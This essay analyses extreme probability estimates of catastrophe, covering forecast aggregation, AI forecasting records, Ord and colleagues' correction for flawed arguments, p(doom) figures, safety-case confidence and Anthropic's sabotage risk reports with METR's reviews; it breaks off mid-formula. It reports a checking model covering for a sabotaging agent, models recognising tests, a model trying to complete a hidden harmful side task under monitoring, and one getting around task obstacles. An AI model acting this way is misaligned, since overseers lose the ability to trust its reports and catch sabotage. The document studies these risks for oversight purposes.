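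Suppose two forecasters start at even odds and each sees a separate piece of evidence that favours an event by 4 to 1. Each says 80%, and so does their average. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. A standard correction turns the average p into

$$p'=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

where a is greater than 1. This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a, and here a = 2 gives exactly the right answer. If both forecasters had seen the same evidence, 80% would have been right all along and the correction would create false confidence.

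That makes the method dangerous for estimating tiny risks. With a = 2, an average estimate of 1% becomes about 0.01%. If ten reviewers have all read the same test results from the same developer, they have mostly the same information, so a hundredfold reduction isn't justified. Finding the right value of a also requires similar past forecasts, which a panel on AI catastrophe doesn't have.

### What AI safety assessors have to learn from

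A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, makes the same sort of forecast hundreds of times a year, and can look up how often it rained in similar conditions. AI safety assessors can have the same advantages for some judgements. For example, they can forecast whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a week, see whether they were right, and do the same for the next safeguard.

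Assessors get almost no feedback on the claim that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. They learn much only if a catastrophe happens, because the absence of one is weak evidence that the risk is as low as they claimed. Suppose an assessor gives each of ten releases a risk of 0.01%, but the true risk is 1% each. The chance of no catastrophe is about 90%, compared with 99.9% if the assessor was right. Ten releases without a catastrophe therefore favour the assessor's figure over one a hundred times as high by a factor of only 1.1.

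The reference class is also a problem. A passed safety test is a cue, like the football team, and assessors learned from earlier models how far to trust it. If a new model can recognize the test, passing it no longer means the same thing. The assessor is then like someone answering trick questions, and may not know it.

Assessors could still build a record on questions that do get answered. Issues in Science and Technology describes a National Research Council report that recommended something similar for intelligence analysts, who would routinely give probabilities precise enough to check later. Such a record would show which assessors are overconfident about ordinary questions. That may not carry over to estimates of catastrophe, and the evidence from AI forecasting so far is discouraging.

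### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first results of a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI performance, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

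| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups did badly here, and the superforecasters did worse. Making the group forecast more extreme, with a = 2, would have lowered it from 2.3% to about 0.06% and doubled the log loss from 3.8 nats to 7.5.

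The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending current trends.

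*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the following years. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

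The worst misses were about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that 339 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed that prediction as "pure fantasy".

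Only some of these were claims of near certainty. A forecast with a median date of 2054 can still include a substantial chance of success by 2026, and the 60% forecast rated the actual outcome more likely than not. Todd's 7% and the superforecasters' 2.3% are closer to zero. "Pure fantasy" sounds more extreme than either, but nobody can score it without knowing what probability Marcus had in mind.

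Some AI forecasts have been about right or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025, which looked only a year ahead, were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear exception was Cybench, a hacking test, which the median forecast underestimated by 20 points. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

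Skill on one kind of question does not always transfer to another. The superforecasters on Tetlock and Karger's panel earned their reputations in geopolitical tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the risk of human extinction or other disasters by 2100. The institute has since asked its panel for the chance that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The forecasts that have resolved are little help in deciding whose answer to believe.

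### What one surprise can show

The Olympiad result did not prove the superforecasters wrong, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that a single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If all 38 resolved questions had been independent 2.3% chances, the probability of at least one such surprise would have been 59%.

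When an event that a forecaster called unlikely happens, it is evidence against the forecaster, and the evidence is much stronger if the forecast was more extreme. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that a forecaster's low numbers are worthless and that the event has a 10% chance of happening. If the forecaster said 2.3% and the event happens, the reader's suspicion should rise from 5% to 19%. If the forecaster said 0.01%, or one in 10,000, it should rise to 98%.

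Several surprises are less damning than they look if they have the same cause. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, which would be very strong evidence that they were overconfident if the outcomes were independent. However, a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses. It is fairer to count them as closer to one large surprise, and to check which other forecasts depend on the same mistake, especially safety assessments that rely on a model being unable to do something.

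### Relying on a confident model

Overseers also use language models in their work, so they can adopt a model's overconfidence in addition to their own. Rathi and colleagues measured how readily people accept confident answers. They recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair, and asked them hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

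On average, they relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues multiplied this figure for each language by how often a model's strongly worded answers were wrong on exam questions, to estimate how often people would accept a confident mistake. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of their three models, the results were:

| Language | Relied on strongly worded answers | Such answers that were wrong | Estimated reliance on wrong answers |
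|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough guess, because it combines reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions and assumes people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not use their own knowledge to reject a bad one. People might do so in real use, though not on questions where they know less than the model.

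Making models hedge more would help only partly. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but people also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. People trusted answers with no expression of confidence even more than strongly worded ones. Rathi and colleagues also cite experiments in which people relied more on models that seemed human or gave explanations, and one in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust.

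An overseer's certainty about a model can dangerously come from the model itself. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an AI agent's activity logs contain no sabotage, or odds of 9 to 1. The reviewer asks another copy of the same model to check the logs, and it reports with 99% confidence that they are clean. If the reviewer treats this report as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 99, the odds become 891 to 1, and the reviewer is now 99.9% sure.

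The value of the model's report depends on how often it would also call sabotaged logs clean. If it calls 98% of clean logs clean but also 20% of sabotaged ones, its report multiplies the odds that the logs are clean by only 4.9, and the reviewer should be about 98% sure. If it would call the logs clean either way, because it shares the agent's blind spots or is covering for it, the reviewer should remain 90% sure, even though the model states the same 99% as in the other cases.

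Adding reviewers does not fix overconfidence if they all read the model's summary instead of the logs. Five reviewers who agree after reading the same summary share one piece of evidence, so moving their average estimate closer to 0% or 100% would count that evidence several times.

A reviewer can measure how well the model detects sabotage by planting logs with known sabotage among the real ones. The model would have to catch about 300 planted cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The result would apply only to sabotage like the planted examples, and only if the model couldn't distinguish the planted logs from the real ones.

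## When the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong

People can't intuitively judge a risk of one in a billion, so figures that small usually come from an argument that combines a theory, a model of the danger and some arithmetic. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe assuming the argument is sound. The chance that the argument contains a mistake is often far larger than the calculated risk.

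### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. A risk report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it says one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1% risk. The total is

$$0.000001\times 0.99+0.01\times 0.01\approx 0.0001$$

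or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so refining the calculation barely helps. If the report's authors got their figure down to one in a billion, the total would fall by only 1%. Halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is close to 0% or 100%. If there is again a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of X if it is, a calculated risk of 10% becomes 9.9%. Doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate, but it will almost always raise an estimate of one in a million, because nearly any value of P(X | ¬A) will be higher than that. Near 100%, the same doubt lowers the estimate.

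### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory (T), model (M) and calculation (C):

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another was written to use metric.

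Error rates are harder to find than anecdotes. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, but the estimated rate from a statistical model was 100 to 1,000 per 100,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues use these figures to suggest, as a reasonable guess, that risk analysts make one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

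None of these rates exactly matches the probability in the formula. A rounding error rarely turns a safe experiment into a dangerous one, and physicists checking whether an accelerator could destroy the Earth are presumably more careful than the average author. But retraction rates leave out flaws that nobody notices. The evidence makes a 0.1% to 1% chance of a serious flaw plausible for an ordinary published argument, but it falls far short of supporting a chance as low as one in a million.

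### The collider case

The test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

Physicists had dealt with similar fears about an earlier American accelerator, the RHIC, including that it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the universe and have not destroyed the stars. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

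The safety case for the RHIC did have a gap. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because even in a universe where such disasters destroy most planets, every observer would be living on one of the survivors. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues rightly present this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But the corrected bound was lower than the original one, so the argument's conclusion still held.

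In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays suggests that charged ones are harmless. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

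Ord and colleagues thought this was much better than a single argument, but still not enough. If society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives, and 6.5 billion people are at stake, P(X | ¬A)P(¬A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments this good has a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive case for a figure that low. CERN went ahead without disaster, but this is weak evidence that the risk was so small, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even a risk of one in 10,000.

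They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, finding separate arguments for the same conclusion, and assigning a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. Separate arguments help most when they are unlikely to share a flaw. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, have a one in 10,000 chance of both being flawed. If a tenth of the flaws in the first also affect the second, perhaps because both use the same data, the chance rises to about one in 900.

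### Cromwell's rule

Researchers may also report that a catastrophe is impossible. P(X | A) is then zero in the formula, but P(X) stays above zero as long as the argument could be wrong.

Statisticians have a related rule against giving any claim a probability of 0 or 1 unless it is logically true or false. Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Evidence changes a belief by multiplying its odds, so someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever the evidence. If they had started at odds of 1 to a million, evidence that multiplied the odds by 100 million would have brought them to 100 to 1 in favour.

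Lindley exempted statements such as 2 + 2 = 4, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, does not in *Infinite Certainty* (2008). He accepts that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but argues that a person should not be completely certain of it, since people can misremember or hallucinate. The two positions are closer than they look, because logic can guarantee a theorem without guaranteeing that the person who checks the proof makes no mistakes.

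Yudkowsky also explains in his essay that anyone who claims 99.99% confidence in a statement is claiming they could make 10,000 independent statements, each equally certain, and be wrong about once. At 99.9999%, they would have to make a million such statements with about one error, which would take about a year at three a minute for 16 hours a day. Yudkowsky thought people might be justified in 99.99% confidence that 2 + 2 = 4, but not that 53 is a prime number.

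The essay refers to a story from a blog post by de Blanc (2008), also titled *Infinite Certainty*. In an online chat, someone who was certain that 7 is prime agreed to pay $100 if it wasn't. They accepted the same bet on 11, 13 and a series of other numbers, turned down several that weren't prime, and then lost on 51, which is 3 × 17.

The story is a good warning about long series of confident claims, but it doesn't show that the first claim deserved less confidence. The loser had grown careless by the time they reached 51. A person can be right to hold one belief at 99.99% without being able to produce 9,999 more that are equally solid. Checking that 53 is prime means trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If a person makes one slip per 1,000 simple calculations, a single check has a 0.4% chance of containing a slip, so it may not justify 99.99% on its own. The chance that two independent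 checks both contain a slip is about 1 in 60,000, so 99.99% seems reasonable for anyone who has checked twice.

### Inside and outside the model

Scott Alexander's 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same idea to forecasting. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That is the confidence inside the argument, but a reader's confidence from outside it should be much lower, because far more than one election model in a billion is wrong.

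A real case came six years later, when Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 US presidential election. Just before the vote, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* gave her a 98% to 99% chance of winning. It reported that a more conservative assumption would give about 95%, and warned that probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. The rival site FiveThirtyEight gave her a 60% to 70% chance.

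That result was 15 to 40 times as likely on FiveThirtyEight's figures. A reader could have allowed in advance for the possibility that the model giving Clinton a 99% chance of winning was badly flawed. If the probability of that was 10%, and her odds were even if it was flawed, her chance of losing rises from 1% to 5.9%.

### Some claims do deserve extreme probabilities

Lotteries could not operate if nobody could justify a probability below one in a million, as Ord and colleagues concede. The formula shows why their argument doesn't change a ticket's probability of winning. Suppose a ticket has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning if the draw is fair, and there is a 1% chance that the draw is rigged. A rigged draw is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so P(X | ¬A) is also about 1 in 10 million and the total stays the same.

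Multiplying the probabilities of many events can give a trustworthy tiny number if the events are independent, but the assumption of independence may be wrong. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is about one in a million. But if one coin in 10,000 has two heads, the chance for a randomly chosen coin is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The chance of one particular mixed sequence of heads and tails stays at about one in a million, because a two-headed coin can't produce it.

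Yudkowsky has admitted to an inconsistency. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the LHC did, yet he did not expect that he could make a million statements as secure as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Counting errors across many equally certain statements measures how reliable a speaker is over a long series, which may be a poor guide to a single well-examined claim.

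### The number nobody knows

P(X | ¬A) is often a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here are the results for the first example, with a calculated risk of one in a million and a 1% chance of a flaw:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of 5,000, so nobody should quote "one in 10,000" as if it were a measurement. This is a valid objection to any exact corrected figure, but it does not justify keeping the original figure of one in a million. Anyone who keeps that figure has to believe the last row, and so needs a reason to think the danger is remote even if the main argument is wrong.

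Sometimes such a reason exists. A sensible starting point for P(X | ¬A) is the probability one would give X based on everything one knows apart from the argument. For the LHC, that knowledge includes the long record of new physics experiments that did not destroy anything. However, those experiments ran at lower energies and, as with cosmic rays, nobody would be alive to look at the record if the outcome had been catastrophic.

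### Imagined dangers

The formula also inflates any danger someone can imagine. Nobody can be certain, for example, that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that this is no reason to stop dropping pencils, because with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

That deals with pencils, but not with a danger that somebody has invented. A critic could claim that a new radio telescope will attract hostile aliens, assume a 1% chance that the astronomers' reassurances are flawed and a 1% risk of disaster if they are, and arrive at a risk of one in 10,000. The formula doesn't prevent this, because its result depends entirely on the two guesses. One way to check them is to consider how many other warnings would deserve the same guesses. If there had been 100,000 equally speculative warnings of lesser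 disasters, each with a risk of one in 10,000, about ten should have come true. If none did, the guesses were too high.

The objection therefore rules out applying the formula automatically as a multiplier. It is much weaker when there is a specific mechanism and independent evidence for parts of that mechanism.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own work. In their example, a report calculates a probability of one in a billion, and allowing for the chance that its argument is wrong raises the estimate to one in a million. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this correction is wrong and that readers should take the report at face value. With a 10% chance that the correction is right, the estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

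### Estimates of AI catastrophe near zero and near one

People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some of these figures are extreme. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen put it at 0%, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put it below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping everyone out. Yudkowsky has given more than 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given 99.9% within a century, the figure in the headline of VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* (2026). He has also gone as high as 99.999999%.

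Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a more moderate figure in September 2026, above 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes it as an example of a number that sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

To see what doubt about the arguments does to these figures, suppose that each person's reasoning has a 10% chance of being badly flawed. Suppose also that the right figure would then be 5%, the median answer when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. Treating "more than" and "less than" as exact gives:

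| | Stated chance of catastrophe | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 0% | 0.5% |
| LeCun | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Hubinger | 10% | 9.5% |
| Yudkowsky | 95% | 86% |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| Yampolskiy (highest figure) | 99.999999% | 90.5% |

Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes Hubinger's figure, but it makes LeCun's fifty times higher. On Yampolskiy's figure of 99.9%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.1% to nearly 10%. On the highest figure, 99.999999%, that chance becomes almost ten million times higher. By Yudkowsky's test, someone who claims 99.999999% certainty should be able to make 100 million equally certain statements and be wrong only about once. At three statements a minute for 16 hours a day, making them all would take 95 years.

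The corrected numbers are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If the fallback figure were 50% instead of 5%, LeCun's estimate would become 5% and Yampolskiy's 95%. The estimates also cover different outcomes and periods, and people are careless about the difference. Shendruk, for example, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Still, under any reasonable assumptions, the extra nines at either end barely change the corrected numbers.

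An argument that the probability of catastrophe is near zero has to rule out every route to it, including routes nobody has thought of, while an argument that the probability is near one has to rule out every way of avoiding it. If that second argument needs six steps and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only 94% certain, before allowing for errors in the reasoning.

Shendruk's complaint about missing data applies to 0% as much as to 10%. If anything, it is a bigger problem for extreme estimates, because 0.01% takes more evidence to justify than 10%. Andreessen's figure has the further problem that, taken literally, no evidence could ever raise it. By contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers is too uncertain to argue for any position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He notes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not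 an extreme view. It is not extreme in the sense used here either, since the same allowance would lower it only to 27.5%.

Some estimates already include this kind of allowance, so applying the formula to them would count the same doubt twice. In 2024, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton put the existential risk from AI at more than 50% in his own view, but at 10% to 20% after taking other people's views into account. People who publish estimates rarely say which kind they are giving.

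### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case makes its argument explicit, so reviewers can ask how likely each part is to be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Developers first build an argument in which each claim follows logically from the claims and evidence below it. Challengers then look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt some part of the argument. No one attaches probabilities until the developers have dealt with the defeaters or accepted the doubts that remain.

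Barrett and colleagues worked through a hypothetical fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if criminals used an AI system for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more. Each stage needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill is relevant only if staff would follow the same procedure under real pressure. Adding the assumption that there are no delays between the stages gives the fragment seven parts.

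Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine them. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the parts hold, then

$$\text{product: } P(C)=p_1p_2\cdots p_n$$

$$\text{sum of doubts: } P(C)\ge 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where C is the overall claim. With illustrative probabilities that included 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown, the product was about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the second method gave a lower bound of zero. To reach 95% for the whole fragment by either method, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. A full safety case has many more parts. If it had 100, each at 99.3%, the product would be about 50%.

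Multiplying is exact only if the parts are independent. The chance that at least one part fails never exceeds the sum of their separate chances of failing, however the parts are related, so Barrett and colleagues are wrong to say that the sum of doubts also assumes independence. The sum is exact when no two parts can fail together.

Wrongly assuming that two claims are independent can make an estimate too low or too high. Suppose each claim is 90% likely to hold, but they hold or fail together because the same underfunded team is responsible for both. If a safety case needs both claims, the right figure is 90%, and assuming independence gives 81%, which is too pessimistic. If the claims are about backups and only one needs to hold, the right figure is still 90%, but assuming independence gives 99%. The assumption was too optimistic in the same way for the separately written programs. Because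 it produces the highest estimates of safety when a developer relies on several layers of protection, it is most dangerous there.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could defend a number for a whole safety case. The number depends on judgements about how likely future events are, including attacks that nobody has yet seen. A more thorough case can also score worse, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate by adjusting the result by hand, but that makes it more subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using the numbers to compare arguments or find weak points. Of 19 safety practitioners interviewed for an earlier study, 13 had a negative view of such numbers and only one had a positive view.

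Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models instead of human experts for the starting probabilities, to make them more reproducible. But reproducibility does not make the probabilities calibrated, and the models may share blind spots.

The search for defeaters looks more useful than the final number. Barrett and colleagues want it to include people from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws, much like Ord and colleagues' red team. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer credited the discovery partly to not sharing the builders' bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

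Confidence in a safety case is also different from the risk estimate in it, and a decision-maker needs both. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of catastrophe is at most one in 10,000, reviewers are 95% confident in the case, and the risk would be 1% if the case were wrong. The formula then gives a total risk of up to about 6 in 10,000, most of it from the reviewers' 5% doubt. A developer can add a margin for this kind of uncertainty, as Anthropic has done, but to choose the size of the margin, it has to guess how dangerous the model would be if the case were wrong.

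## What developers have claimed about the safety of their models

At least nine times between October 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that a model, acting on its own and against the company's intentions, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic first called this risk sabotage and later "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and it adjusted the definition over that period.

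| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same as for Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low (corrected from "low") |
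| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic published long reports to support the October, February, April and August ratings. The other ratings come from system cards, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and the card for Opus 4.8, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The rating for Mythos 5 changed from "very low" in June to "low" in August, although the model was the same.

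### The first three reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was a practice run, because Opus 4 was not yet capable enough for Anthropic's policy to require such a report. It based its rating on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

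In one test, the model had to do an ordinary task and also complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task.

Bowman and colleagues were "reasonably confident" in the rating. However, they were not highly confident that their tests had brought out the model's full abilities, and they expected near-future models to be able to subvert many of the assessments. They also warned that the risk could rise substantially if any of the main reasons for the rating, such as the model's limited ability, became weaker.

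By February 2026 that support was weaker. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but it now relied on experience with earlier models and on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits for dangerous goals. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 could not undermine that assessment and had limited ability to plan without writing its reasoning down.

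The February report rated three other risks. The risk from AI that automates research was "very low", and the risk that individuals or small groups would use a model to make known chemical or biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". The risk that better-resourced groups would use one to make new kinds of weapons was "low", with substantial uncertainty. That month, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Ruling this out required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

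Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far. But the model was much more capable than earlier ones, people used it with less supervision, and it sometimes took worrying steps to get around obstacles in its tasks. Because the jump in ability was unusually large, Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of its earlier models.

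Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant risk with this model, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. The risk rating rose but remained "very low".

### METR's reviews

Anthropic asked METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its arguments. METR read the unredacted October report and interviewed key staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each main claim on its reasoning, the information behind it, and whether METR agrees with it.

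METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, although it found at least one significant problem with the argument for that rating. It only "mostly agreed" that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and that the model was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals. METR thought the model could in theory do simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely given the model's limited abilities and the record of earlier models.

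METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers a separate report on Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the rating but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so more might remain undetected, and the model's ability to recognize tests could have distorted the results. METR added that its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

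Weeks without a visible incident are only moderate evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a dangerous model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in that time. The absence of one then halves the odds that the model is dangerous, which lowers a 1% probability to about 0.5%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of about 100.

In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

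METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had had only that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

The model may well be safe, but the survey is weak evidence that it is. Suppose the survey would give a reassuring result 80% of the time if the model could not automate research, and 60% of the time if it could. A reassuring result would then multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 1.3.

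This matters most when the developer reuses the argument, because a survey that usually gives reassuring results will probably do so for the next model too, whether or not that model is safe. METR's other evidence was about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR noted in an updated review that neither the report nor the review applied to Mythos Preview.

### The August 2026 argument

The August report sets out its argument about misalignment much more formally. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent. For misalignment that arises by accident and causes harm in one of eight listed ways, such as tampering with safety research, the sum is

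$$R=\sum_i p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

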